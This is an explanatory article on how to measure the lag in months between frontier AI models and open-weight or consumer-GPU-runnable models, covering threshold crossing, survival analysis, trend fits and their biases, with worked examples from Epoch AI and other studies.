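# Measuring how many months locally runnable AI models trail the frontier

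## What a lag in months compares

In August 2025 Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI progress, reported that anyone with one top-end gaming graphics card could run AI models that matched the best in the world from 6 to 12 months earlier. The card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, was priced under $2,500. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) listed the report among its most viewed short pieces of the year and restated the lag as "a year or less". It concluded that policymakers should expect whatever appears at the frontier to be widely available, without restrictions, probably in under a year.

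The lag is the time between a frontier model reaching some level of ability and a model of a more restricted class reaching the same level. In practice, the level is a score on a test. One example in Epoch AI's data is EXAONE 4.0 32B, which LG AI Research released in July 2025 and which fits on an RTX 5090. It scored 74% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75% in December 2024, so on this test a model that runs on a home computer was about seven months behind. To get the headline figure, Epoch fitted a line to many such scores for each group of models and measured the distance between the lines.

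EXAONE could not necessarily do everything o1 could. Epoch warned that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks, which would make the lag in everyday use somewhat longer. The newsletter Interconnects takes a similar view of the leading Chinese open models, though it also calls them "genuinely strong".

### What runs on a home computer

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking them, and a model's score is usually the percentage it gets right. The frontier is the best score any model had reached by a given date, so it never falls. In Epoch AI's data, o1 held the top score on GPQA Diamond at the end of 2024, and xAI's Grok 4 held it in July 2025, at 87%.

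Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, because its developer has released its parameters, the billions of numbers set during training. The developer of a closed model keeps the parameters private and sells access to the model through its own servers.

A model that can be downloaded can't always be run locally, usually because it needs too much memory. A graphics card works fastest when the whole model fits in the card's own memory (VRAM), which is 24 GB on an RTX 4090 and 32 GB on an RTX 5090. Developers commonly publish parameters as 16-bit numbers, which take two bytes each, so a model with 32 billion parameters takes up 64 GB. Quantization stores each number in fewer bits. At 4 bits, the same model takes up about 16 GB and fits on either card with room for the text being processed, though usually with some loss of quality.

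Whether a mixture-of-experts model fits on a graphics card depends on its total number of parameters, because the computer has to store all of them even though the model uses only some, the active parameters, for each token (a word or a piece of one). Epoch AI lists Meta's Llama 4 Scout as having 17 billion active parameters and 109 billion in total. It does roughly as much computation per token as a 17-billion-parameter model, but storing all its parameters at 4 bits each takes about 55 GB of memory.

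### Gaps in time and gaps in points

In an invented example, we follow two records for 14 months on a test scored out of 100. One is the frontier score, and the other is the best score of any local model, meaning an open-weight model that runs on one or two consumer graphics cards.

| Month | Frontier score | Best local score | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 25 | 15 |
| 6 | 55 | 25 | 30 |
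| 9 | 55 | 40 | 15 |
| 12 | 70 | 40 | 30 |
| 14 | 70 | 55 | 15 |

On a chart, the frontier and local records each form a staircase that stays flat until a new model beats the record. The horizontal gap is the time between the two staircases at a given score. Frontier models reached 40 points in month 0 and local models in month 9, so the lag at 40 points is nine months. At 55 points it is eight months (month 6 to month 14). The vertical gap is the difference in points on a given date. It doubled from 15 points in month 9 to 30 in month 12, although no local model got worse. At 70 points the horizontal gap can't be measured yet, because no local model has reached that score.

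*Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* draws these staircases with real results from WeirdML, a test built on unusual machine-learning problems. A horizontal line marks each delay, running from the first closed model to reach a score to the first open model to reach it. *How far behind is open-source AI?* calculates the delays on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of several benchmarks. It gets 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3, which scored level with Claude 3 Opus, and 3.4 months for GLM-5.2, which scored level with GPT-5.4. EXAONE's gap can also be measured in months or points. It was seven months behind o1 and 13 points behind Grok 4, which had come out six days earlier.

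Lags are often reported in months because points on one test mean little on another. According to Epoch AI, Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, scores 51% on GPQA Diamond, 50% on the hard mathematics problems of MATH Level 5, 10% on a mock American mathematics contest and 8% on the hacking exercises of Cybench. Gaps between models are just as hard to compare across tests. Epoch AI found that Microsoft's Phi-4 trailed o1 by 20 percentage points on GPQA Diamond and by 29 on MATH Level 5, but we can't say which gap is worse because there is no way to convert points on one test into points on the other.

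Benchmarks also become less useful as models approach full marks, and researchers move on to harder ones. A SemiAnalysis history of open models splits the years since 2022 into eras, and for mid-2023 it uses four benchmarks that helped define the state of the art then. A chart of point scores from that era can't simply continue into 2026.

Release dates have neither problem, so we can compare lags from different tests, though they may differ. In the consumer-card study, Epoch AI found an average lag of 6.3 months on the Artificial Analysis index and 12.4 months on LM Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers.

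The drawback is that the same lag in months can represent different gaps in ability. Epoch AI estimates that frontier models gained about 8 points a year before April 2024, and about 15 points a year after it, on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score per model that it computes from many benchmarks. A six-month lag therefore equaled about 4 points in the earlier period and 7.5 in the later one, a larger gap in ability as far as an index of benchmarks can measure it. Local models could have cut their lag from twelve months to six between the two periods and still been almost as many points behind. A separate analysis by Epoch AI starts the faster period in September 2024, with the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering), and estimates 14 points a year since then, which would make a six-month lag equal to about 7 points.

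### Open-weight models and local models

People often confuse two lags. One is how far the best open-weight models of any size trail the best closed models. The other is how far models that fit on consumer hardware trail everything else.

Most published figures cover open-weight models of any size, and the recent ones show fairly short lags. Epoch AI put the average at four months for January to May 2026. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a looser estimate of less than one year on prominent benchmarks. The lag tends to be longer than four months on narrower skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its results, includes lags of about seven months for reasoning about photos of furniture assembly and six to seven months for cyber capabilities, both from autumn 2026.

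None of these figures directly measures what a home computer can do. Kimi K2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2025, has about a trillion parameters, according to Epoch AI. Even at 4 bits per parameter, its weights take up about 500 GB, which is the memory of sixteen RTX 5090s. A four-month lag for open models therefore can't be read as the lag for models that run on a gaming card.

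Local models are a subset of open-weight models, so the local lag can't be shorter than the open-weight lag when both are measured with the same test, reference model and comparison rule. The two lags can be equal, though. Phi-4, which trailed o1 by 20 points on GPQA Diamond, was the best downloadable model on that test at the time, according to Epoch AI. It was also a local model, since its roughly 15 billion parameters take up only 8 GB at 4 bits.

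Epoch AI described its estimate of a 6 to 12 month lag for models that run on a single gaming card as consistent with its earlier estimate of 5 to 22 months for open-weight models of any size. The ranges overlap, but the upper end is lower for the single-card models, even though the more restricted class should trail the frontier by at least as much as the broader one. This is probably because the studies covered different periods and tests and summarised them differently, so the comparison doesn't show that limiting models to one card shortens the lag.

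The range of 5 to 22 months comes from a 2024 Epoch report, an early attempt to state the gap between open and closed models in months. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on policy for open-weight AI, notes that the lag varied within this range by task. Ben Cottier, the lead researcher on the Epoch report, told Time that the gap was about one year. The magazine gave the example of Llama 3.1 405B, which matched the first version of GPT-4 when it came out in July 2024, about 16 months after GPT-4. At 4 bits per weight, the Llama model needs about 200 GB of memory, so these early figures describe models that run on data-centre machines.

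### The choices in every estimate

The Llama example also shows how much the lag depends on the reference score, the frontier score used for comparison. The lag was 16 months against GPT-4 but about one month against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was then the best closed model, and Epoch AI rated Llama 3.1 405B on a par with it on the ECI. Both figures are defensible. Closed models had gained only about 4 ECI points in the fifteen months between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so a model could match GPT-4 very late and still be close behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

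Every estimate also needs a rule for deciding when one model has caught up with another. For its figure of four months in 2026, Epoch AI counted an open-weight model as caught up unless the closed model's lead was larger than noise in the scores could explain. Requiring the open-weight model to score strictly higher would have given six months. Over the same period, open-weight models trailed by an average of 8 ECI points. At the frontier's pace of 14 points a year, that gap equals nearly seven months of progress, which is closer to the stricter rule's estimate.

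The choice of test can also change the measured lag, even when the model and the evaluators stay the same. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) evaluated GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, on two kinds of hacking task. On narrow exercises, it performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. On cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that take many steps to attack, it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI's published lag of 4 to 7 months is the time between the release of those two models and that of GLM-5.2.

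An estimate for local models also has to specify the hardware. Epoch AI included only models that fit entirely in one card's VRAM at 4 bits, which it interpreted as at most 28 billion parameters in the RTX 4090 era and 40 billion after the RTX 5090 came out. EXAONE 4.0 32B therefore qualifies only under the later limit. Allowing a second card would also change which models qualify. Llama 4 Scout's parameters take up 55 GB, which is far too much for one RTX 5090 but less than the 64 GB on two.

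## Timing when each group of models first reaches a score

Threshold crossing measures the lag by fixing some scores in advance and timing how long the restricted class of models takes to reach each of them after the frontier does. On a single benchmark it works like this:

1. Choose the thresholds, for example every 5 points from 5% upwards.
2. For each threshold, find the first frontier model to reach it and start a clock on that model's release date.
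3. Stop the clock on the release date of the first model in the restricted class to reach the same threshold.
4. Count the time on the clock as one measurement of the lag. If no model in the restricted class has reached the threshold yet, the clock keeps running.

OpenAI released o1-preview, an early reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, on 20 January 2025, and R1 crossed several of the thresholds that o1-preview had crossed first. The two releases are 130 days, or about 4.3 months, apart.

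R1 could reach the threshold without being as good as o1-preview. If o1-preview had scored 54% on some test and R1 51%, both would have crossed the 50% threshold, and the measurement would have ended with R1 still three points behind. Matching o1-preview's score can take much longer. SemiAnalysis, which averaged several reasoning benchmarks into one score, found R1 12.1 points short of o1-preview. DeepSeek closed that gap with an updated R1 in May 2025, 8.5 months after o1-preview came out.

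### A study of 17 benchmarks

The 4.3-month example comes from *How far behind are open models?* (2026), a study on the forum LessWrong that applies threshold crossing to 17 benchmarks. Håvard Tveit Ihle, an AI researcher who also runs WeirdML, announced it in late May 2026. The study covers open-weight models of any size, but it shows what using the method with real data involves.

The questions are private for eight of the benchmarks and public for nine. Most of the scores come from Epoch AI's Benchmarking Hub, a public collection of results. After exclusions, the researchers had about 110 measurements. As of May 2026, open models trailed by roughly 8 to 10 months on the private tests and 4 to 6 months on the public ones. In both groups, the lag was smallest around January 2025, when R1 came out, and has grown since.

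The two groups share no benchmarks, so their agreement is some evidence that the trend is real. It is weaker evidence than two independent confirmations would be, because a release like R1 can set records in both groups at once. When the researchers kept only Chinese open models, the results barely changed from the July 2024 release of Meta's Llama 3.1 onward. Before that, the Chinese models were notably further behind.

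The procedure assumes that every benchmark has tested every important model, which is rarely true. If a benchmark skipped the open model that would have reached a threshold first, the recorded date for open models is too late and the measured lag is too long. Skipping the first closed model makes the lag too short, because the recorded date for closed models is then too late. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, judge for each threshold whether the two recorded models would plausibly still have been first if the benchmark had tested every relevant model. They rejected a threshold when a missing major model would probably have changed the gap significantly.

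The researchers then reviewed the judgements by hand and overruled some, always to accept data points they thought Opus had been too conservative about. They also counted each pair of models only once per benchmark, even if the pair shared several thresholds. Otherwise, one big jump in scores could add many copies of the same measurement to the data.

This leaves a fair amount of room for judgement. The researchers say they were strict in selecting benchmarks but more liberal in accepting marginal data points from them. Opus also wrote nearly all the code. But the data, the code and the reasons for each decision are public, so anyone who distrusts the marginal points can rerun the analysis without them.

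An appendix, which Opus wrote and the researchers lightly edited, traces who ran each test:

| Who produced the scores | Public tests | Private tests |
|---|---|---|
| One independent evaluator, with comparable settings for every model | GPQA Diamond, MATH Level 5, OTIS Mock AIME | WeirdML, SimpleBench, METR Time Horizons |
| Mostly one evaluator, with a significant caveat | Aider Polyglot, Humanity's Last Exam | FrontierMath, FrontierMath Tier 4, ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2, FictionLiveBench |
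| Largely developers' own figures or outside submissions | GSM8K, MMLU, MMLU-Pro, Terminal-Bench | None |

The private tests generally have better-documented scores, so the difference between their lag of 8 to 10 months and the public tests' lag of 4 to 6 months could partly reflect who ran the tests. Epoch AI's data had almost no results for Chinese open models on Humanity's Last Exam, a public set of very hard academic questions, so the researchers added five by hand from public or self-reported sources. Every date on which an open model first reached a given score on that test comes from those five results. Developers usually report scores from settings that suit their own models, which would make open models appear to reach a score sooner and the public lag look shorter.

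The known problems with the private tests could make the lag look longer than it is. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, and has access to most of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI puzzles, has to send its questions to closed developers' servers to test their models. If either kind of exposure raised closed models' scores, the lag is being measured from too early a date. The appendix concludes from these two cases that the risk is overstating the gap, but the self-reported scores on Humanity's Last Exam could understate it. A cleaner comparison would use only the six tests in the table's top row, three public and three private.

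The researchers suspect that open developers fail to filter test questions out of their training data, tune their models to the tests, or both. They think this probably affects private tests too, though less, because developers train on the kinds of task that benchmarks tend to contain. If so, the lag on real work would be longer than even the private tests suggest, though they label this as speculation. Interconnects observes that open models are very far behind on WeirdML and ARC-AGI-2, but both are among the study's eight private tests, so this doesn't add much independent support.

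Splitting the tests by subject didn't help the researchers explain the gap. The lag was clearly longer on reasoning tests than in the other categories, but all three reasoning tests were private.

### Forward-looking and backward-looking lags

The 4.3 months between o1-preview and R1 could count as the lag in September 2024, when o1-preview came out, or in January 2025, when R1 did. Forward-looking dating uses the earlier date and measures how long open models took to match what closed models could do then. Backward-looking dating uses the later date and measures how much earlier closed models had reached the level that open models had just matched.

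Someone preparing for the spread of a new capability usually wants the forward-looking lag, but nobody can know it yet for recent frontier models. If a closed model crossed a threshold five months ago and no open model has followed, the observation is censored, meaning we only know that the lag is at least five months.

On the WeirdML benchmark, neither R1 nor its May 2025 update caught up with the advance that o1-preview had begun. Three more Chinese models, Qwen3, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, then roughly matched DeepSeek but went no further. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reported that open models still hadn't matched the advance after 11 months. A forward-looking average that counted only lags that had already ended would have left this one out.

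Leaving out thresholds that open models have not yet reached biases the forward-looking estimate downward, because shorter lags are observed first. Suppose closed models cross five thresholds on the same day, and open models will reach them 4, 6, 8, 12 and 15 months later. The true average lag is 9 months, but an analyst who looks after 10 months sees only the lags of 4, 6 and 8 months and gets an average of 6.

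Survival analysis, a branch of statistics that medical researchers use when some patients outlive the trial, keeps the unfinished clocks in the calculation. Its most common tool, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, works out the share of gaps that stay open for longer than a given time t:

S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

The product has one factor for each length of time, up to t, at which some gap closed. In each factor, d is the number of gaps that closed at that length and n is the number that had lasted at least that long. In the example, the share still open is 60% after 6 months and (1 − 1/5) × (1 − 1/4) × (1 − 1/3), or 40%, after 8 months. The median lag is the first length at which the share falls to half or less, so it is 8 months, which is also the true median of the five gaps. The two gaps still open count in n, even though their final lengths are unknown.

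This would improve estimates of model lags without fully correcting them. The estimator assumes that a threshold local models haven't yet reached has the same prospects as others that were still unreached equally long after the frontier reached them, but the remaining thresholds are often the hardest on the test. One strong release can also reach many thresholds at once, so 20 thresholds may provide much less information than 20 patients would in a medical study.

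The 17-benchmark study deals with censoring by dating its lags backward. It excludes gaps that are still open from today's estimate and gaps that were still open in 2024 from the 2024 estimate, so the two estimates can be compared fairly.

Backward-looking dating produces some odd-looking numbers. One reader asked how Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026, could appear ten months behind on ARC-AGI-2 when more recent closed models had similar scores. Ihle replied that Kimi K2.5 was less than ten months behind. It had closed a gap that had been open for about ten months, and the method assigns each gap to the release that closes it.

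The backward-looking figure also changes only when an open model reaches a new threshold. If developers stopped releasing better open models, the figure would stay at its last measured value, even as the delay kept growing for every threshold that frontier models had reached and open models had not.

### Finding the match for one model

A variant of the method starts from a single open model instead of a grid of thresholds. If the model came out on date D with score S, and T is the earliest date on which any closed model had scored at least S, then

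lag = D − T.

*How far behind is open-source AI?* applies this formula to scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index from 17 June 2026. Of 324 open-weight models, it keeps the 23 that outscored every earlier open-weight model. GLM-5.2 had the highest score of these, 51, and trailed GPT-5.4 by 3.4 months. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the smallest lag, at 2.2 months behind Claude Sonnet 4.6. The highest closed score at the time was 60, from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The 3.4-month lag therefore applies only to GLM-5.2's score and does not limit how long open models will take to gain the remaining nine points.

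The single-model rule can give a much shorter lag than a grid of thresholds, even from the same scores. Suppose closed models reach 40 points in month 0, 55 in month 6 and 70 in month 12. The best open model scores 35 until month 15, when a new one scores 70.

| Thresholds the new open model crosses | Month a closed model first reached them | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 15 |
| 45, 50, 55 | 6 | 9 |
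| 60, 65, 70 | 12 | 3 |

Counting each pair of models once, the threshold method gives lags of 15, 9 and 3 months, which average 9. The single-model rule uses only the new model's own score of 70 and gives 3 months. It can never give a longer lag than the threshold method for the same release, because closed models can't have reached a higher score before a lower one. Kimi K2.5's ten-month lag comes from the older, lower thresholds in a similar case.

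This probably explains part of the difference between the recent lags on the Artificial Analysis plot, which are about 2 to 3.5 months, and the lag in the 17-benchmark study. It doesn't obviously explain why the two trends are opposite. The lag on the plot peaked at nearly ten months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and has shrunk since, while the lag in the study was smallest in January 2025 and has grown since.

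The make-up of the index may account for some of this. Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, applied the same look-back rule to the index and also found a shrinking lag, which would reach zero in early December 2026 if it followed a straight line. But when he applied the rule to 18 separate measures from Artificial Analysis, the average lag stayed flat at just under five months. Open models' lag on coding had fallen from 15 months to one or two, while on most of the other measures it had grown moderately. The source is a short blog post by a founder of the AI company Doubleword, but the contrast is a good reason not to extrapolate from the index alone.

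SemiAnalysis also says the lag is shrinking, with open models taking half as long to catch up in each new era. It measures how long an open model takes to pass the closed model that opened the era. In the current era, of models that act as agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after 6 months. These times are 44% and 29% shorter than the 8.5 months it took to match o1-preview, so the size of the drop depends on which closed model we treat as the start of the era. With only three eras, the halving looks more like a rough description than a measured rate.

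### Lucky scores and near matches

Every benchmark score contains some luck, and the first model to cross a threshold is more likely than average to have had good luck, an effect called the winner's curse. On *WeirdML*, a model's performance on the same task varies a lot between runs, so each model normally gets at least five runs per task. Three expensive closed models, o3-pro, Claude 4 Opus and GPT-4.5, got only two, so their averages are noisier and more likely to land well above or below the models' true level.

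Luck is more likely to start the clock early than to stop it early, because benchmarks typically test more closed models than open ones. This makes the measured lag too long. Suppose several models have a true score of 48%, and measurement error has a standard deviation of 2 points. Each model has about a 16% chance of scoring 50% or more. If the benchmark tests five such closed models, the chance that at least one reaches 50% by luck is 58%, compared with 16% for a single open model of the same ability. The 17-benchmark study acknowledges this bias but doesn't correct for it.

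Hosting can also lengthen the measured lag. Evaluators who run private tests don't want their questions to end up in a developer's training data, so they often run open models through outside companies that promise to keep no data. *How far behind are open models?* notes that WeirdML, FrontierMath and METR's tests all work this way. Bugs in a hosting company's set-up can make a model perform slightly worse, and small losses are hard to detect. An open model that loses two points this way may miss a threshold, and the measured lag then grows until the next release. Since this mostly affects private tests, it is another possible reason for their longer lag.

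Evaluators can limit the problem by controlling how they run the models. SemiAnalysis produced most of its own scores and ran open models with the software versions and settings that were current at their release. AISI used outside hosts for its hacking tests. It says in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) that its set-up probably underestimates open models slightly, but it attributes this to making no special effort to get the best performance out of them.

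A small difference in scores can also change which closed model counts as the match. Kimi K2.7 Code, which Moonshot released on 12 June 2026, scores 150.07 on the Epoch Capabilities Index in Epoch AI's data. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro, released on 7 October 2025, scores 150.48, so the single-model rule gives a lag of at least 8.1 months. If Kimi had scored half a point higher, the match would have moved to a later release and the lag would have shrunk, unless another closed model had reached that score by October 2025. Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges are 147.2 to 156.3 for Kimi and 147.4 to 157.3 for GPT-5 Pro, so a half-point difference is almost no evidence of which model is better. A statistical version of the rule, which treats scores as equal when their difference is within the noise, avoids some of these jumps.

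Repeated runs don't remove the difficulty when models behave differently over the course of a task. AISI gave each model ten runs on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, so its match on this task was the older Claude Opus 4.5. AISI treats the resulting longer lag as weaker evidence because it has only a few such simulations and many more narrow tasks.

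### Applying the method to local models

For local models, the lag at each score should end when an open-weight model that fits the chosen hardware first reaches that score. Kimi K2, with its trillion parameters, would be too large to count. The starting date may need to change too. The 17-benchmark study starts from the first closed model to reach a score, but a lag behind the frontier should start from the first model of any kind, because a large open-weight model could get there before the closed ones.

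On GPQA Diamond, EXAONE 4.0 32B scored 74% and o1 scored 75%. The single-model rule accepts o1 as a match and gives the same seven-month lag as before, provided that no earlier closed model had scored 74%. With thresholds every 5 points, EXAONE passed 70% but missed 75% by one point, so the lag measured from o1 at 75% would have remained censored until another local model reached that score.

The larger problem is a shortage of scores. Even for open-weight models of any size, Ihle says only a few benchmarks combine good coverage of open and closed models, a fairly long record and directly comparable results. Models small enough to run on a gaming card have far fewer independent scores. If a benchmark leaves out the local model that would have reached a score first, the lag is measured to the next tested local model that reaches it, and comes out too long. Using developers' own figures for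 the missing scores can make the lag look too short, as with the open models on Humanity's Last Exam.

Censoring is also worse for local models. Their best score is usually lower than the best open-weight score, so they have yet to reach more of the thresholds that the frontier has passed, and an average of completed lags would leave out more of the slow cases. Survival analysis would be more useful here than for open-weight models in general, but it needs a reasonable number of completed lags.

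Local models have a practical advantage in testing because an evaluator with a suitable graphics card can run a private test at home without sending the questions to anyone. This also removes the outside host as a source of hidden errors. The score then applies to that particular set-up, including the quantized version of the model and the length of text that fits in memory.

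## Fitting trends to frontier and local scores

A trend fit replaces the two staircases with straight lines. The analyst plots frontier scores against release dates, finds the line that passes closest to them, does the same for local scores, and measures the lag as the horizontal distance between the lines. Every score affects the result, so a single release matters less than in threshold crossing. But the method assumes that each group of models improved at a steady rate.

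The main trend fit for local models is the consumer-card study that Venkat Somala and Luke Emberson published at Epoch AI in August 2025.

### How the consumer-card study works

Epoch AI's collection of results is weighted towards models near the frontier and has few small open ones, so Somala and Emberson first had to find the best local models elsewhere. They searched Artificial Analysis and the OpenLLM Leaderboard for models within the study's size limits that were at or near the top when they came out. The OpenLLM Leaderboard covered open models widely until it closed in February 2025.

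They compared these models with the frontier on four measures: GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro (a broad test of knowledge and reasoning), the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and LM Arena ratings. GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro had good data and had stayed difficult for a reasonably long time. The index includes both tests, so similar lags on these three measures are not three independent findings. For LM Arena, they used ratings that adjust for answer style.

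When a local model had several scores for the same test, the researchers preferred Artificial Analysis's figure, then Epoch AI's, then the developer's own. They put developers' figures last because these tend to be slightly higher than independent ones. A separate comparison by Epoch AI found that most developers' GPQA scores were close to its own results, but that comparison looked at each developer's best model, which is rarely small. The study leaves out some potentially important local models because they had no usable score from any source.

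The researchers then regressed the record scores on release date to get a slope in points per year for each group. They used a bootstrap to estimate how uncertain the slopes were. They drew 500 random samples of the data, in which some models appeared more than once and others not at all, and refitted the line to each sample. The confidence interval is the middle 90% of the 500 slopes.

The study reports no such interval for the lags. To get one, we would have to refit both lines to each sample, calculate the lag each time and take the middle 90% of the results. That interval would cover only uncertainty about which models are in the data, not differences between evaluators. On GPQA Diamond, all the frontier scores come from Epoch AI, while most of the local ones come from Artificial Analysis.

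The published lags are averages of the distance between the frontier and local trend lines. The last column below shows the result of applying the single-model rule to the newest local record in the same data.

| Measure | Average lag from the trend fit, in months | Newest local record and its frontier match | Lag of that record, in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 7.4 | EXAONE 4.0 32B, o1 | 7.3 |
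| MMLU-Pro | 7.3 | EXAONE 4.0 32B, o1 | 7.3 |
| Artificial Analysis index | 6.3 | Qwen3 30B-A3B-2507, o3-mini | 5.9 |
| LM Arena | 12.4 | Qwen3 30B-A3B-2507, o1 | 7.8 |

The two methods give nearly the same results on the first three measures. On LM Arena their estimates differ by almost five months, and the 12.4-month estimate is the source of the upper end of Epoch AI's headline range of 6 to 12 months.

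### The lag between two lines

Let t be the date in months, and write the two fitted lines as

frontier score = a + b·t

local score = c + d·t

Here a and c are the scores at the starting date, and b and d are the points gained per month. To find the lag at date t, we need the earlier date s at which the frontier line was at the same height as the local line is now. Setting a + b·s = c + d·t gives s = (c + d·t − a)/b, so

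lag = t − s = t − (c + d·t − a)/b.

The lag equals the vertical gap between the lines at date t divided by the frontier's pace b. An error in the local scores therefore shifts the lag by the error divided by b. On GPQA Diamond, where frontier scores rose by about 28 points a year, a two-point difference between evaluators would change the lag by 0.9 months.

The lag changes by 1 − d/b months each month, where d is the slope of the local line and b is the slope of the frontier line. It stays constant if the slopes are equal and shrinks if the local line is steeper. A single average lag does not show this decline.

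In the clearest case, LM Arena, Epoch AI found that local models gained 125 rating points a year and frontier models gained 80. The lag between the two trend lines therefore shrinks by 125/80 − 1, or about 0.56 months, every month. Over two years, roughly the span of the local data, it falls by 13.5 months. The lag falls at a constant rate, so its average equals its value at the midpoint. An average of 12.4 months implies a lag of about 19 months at the start, in August 2023, and 5.7 months at the end, in the summer of 2025.

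12.4 months is therefore the wrong figure for how far local models trailed the frontier in August 2025, but 5.7 may be too low. Qwen3 30B-A3B-2507, which Alibaba released on 29 July 2025, had a rating of 1,382. The first frontier model above that level was o1, with 1,398 on 5 December 2024, 7.8 months earlier.

### What the Arena scores support

The single-model rule can understate the lag, because o1 may have passed 1,382 by a wide margin. The previous frontier record was 1,367, from the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If the frontier had improved smoothly, it would have passed 1,382 between the releases of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's October version and o1, which puts Qwen3's lag between 7.8 and 9.2 months.

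The same can be done for the other local records within the range of Epoch AI's frontier ratings. The last column gives the lag between the two trend lines on each model's release date, after refitting both to the published scores.

| Local record | Released | Rating | Months since the first frontier model above it | Months since the last frontier record below it | Months between the fitted lines |
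|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | June 2024 | 1,286 | 7.6 | 12.4 | 13.7 |
| QwQ-32B | March 2025 | 1,336 | 9.8 | 12.2 | 9.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | March 2025 | 1,363 | 4.6 | 10.0 | 8.9 |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B-2507 | July 2025 | 1,382 | 7.8 | 9.2 | 6.4 |

The fitted lag is above the first model's range and below the last model's. The lag may well have shrunk, but probably by less than 0.56 months per month.

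Most of the trouble comes from the early local models. Three of the seven local records, starting with Vicuna-13B in August 2023, have lower ratings than any frontier model in the data, the lowest of which is GPT-4 at 1,275. Estimating when the frontier reached their ratings therefore means extending the frontier line backwards. The extended line reaches Vicuna's rating in December 2021, 18 months before the first frontier rating. This gives a lag of nearly 20 months for Vicuna, based on the assumption that the frontier had been improving at the same steady pace all along.

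The refitted lag averages 13 months over the full two years, close to the published 12.4. The average falls to just under 10 months if it includes only the period when the local trend line was within the range of observed frontier ratings. With that restriction, the study's headline figure would have been roughly 6 to 10 months.

The estimated lag also depends on which frontier models are included in the fit. According to the study, its regressions use the top model at each date, but the published slope of 80 points a year matches a line through all 19 frontier models with a rating. A line through only the eight that set a record rises by 91 points a year. With that line, the lag would shrink by 0.37 months per month and end at 8.8 months instead of 6.4, but its two-year average would hardly change.

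### Smoothing out uneven releases

A trend fit is most useful when frontier scores rise in large jumps. On GPQA Diamond, o1 raised the record from 62% to 75%, so the single-model rule matches every local score in between to o1. By that rule, the research model s1.1-32B, which scored 63.6% in February 2025, is only 2.2 months behind. EXAONE 4.0 32B scored over ten points higher that July but is 7.3 months behind.

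If we instead look up both scores on a line fitted to the frontier records, the lags are 5.5 and 6.1 months. The difference between the two models almost disappears, because most of it came from when OpenAI happened to release o1. A lucky score also has a smaller effect, because it tilts the line slightly instead of setting the date for a whole range of scores.

The pseudonymous newsletter writer scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers fitted lines on similar grounds. Matching a model to the next frontier model above it makes the lag too short, and matching it to the one below makes it too long. A regression treats both sides alike and also shows whether the gap is growing or shrinking. But scaling01 notes that the answer depends on the type of regression and that a smooth line hides breaks in the trend.

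### When progress speeds up

A break in the frontier's trend can make a constant lag look like a changing one. Suppose the frontier gains 8 points in one year and 15 in the next, roughly the two rates Epoch AI found on the ECI, and local models follow exactly 12 months behind. The local models gain only 8 points in each of those years because they are still repeating the frontier's slower period.

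A single line fitted to the frontier scores has a slope of 11.5 points a year. The real lag stayed at 12 months, but with a local slope of 8 points a year, the formula gives a lag that grows by 0.30 months per month, from 6.5 months at the start to 13.8 at the end, with an average of 10.2.

Analysts can test for a change in slope before they rely on a single trend line. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* fitted two connected line segments to the scores of the 17 models that set ECI records between December 2021 and December 2025. It tried 5,000 dates for the join and kept the one with the smallest errors, 8 April 2024. Two segments always fit at least as well as one, so the paper also compared them using the Akaike information criterion, which penalises extra parameters and for which lower is better. The two segments scored 43.6 and the single line 48.8. When the paper resampled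 the records 2,000 times, the two segments had the lower score in 90% of the samples.

The date of the break is much less certain than its existence. The 90% interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024, just before the first reasoning models came out. Epoch AI later fitted separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models instead, with slopes of 14 and 6 ECI points a year, respectively. And scaling01 sees a second, more debatable break in November 2025, when Claude Opus 4.5 came out and models began to work as agents.

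Splitting the lines at a break would fix the problem in my invented example, but there is rarely enough data on local models to do this. On LM Arena, a split at the first reasoning models would leave four local records before the break and three after it.

### Scores near the ceiling

Tests with a maximum score cause the opposite error. Frontier models gain less as they approach 100%, while local models in the middle of the scale are still gaining quickly. The local trend line is then steeper, so the lag appears to shrink even if local models are following the frontier's path a constant number of months behind.

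A logistic fit reduces this effect. It fits straight lines to the log-odds of a score p, ln(p/(1 − p)), which has no upper limit. Going from 84% to 87% adds 0.24 to the log-odds, twice as much as going from 50% to 53%. The formula for the lag stays the same, but a, b, c and d now describe these lines.

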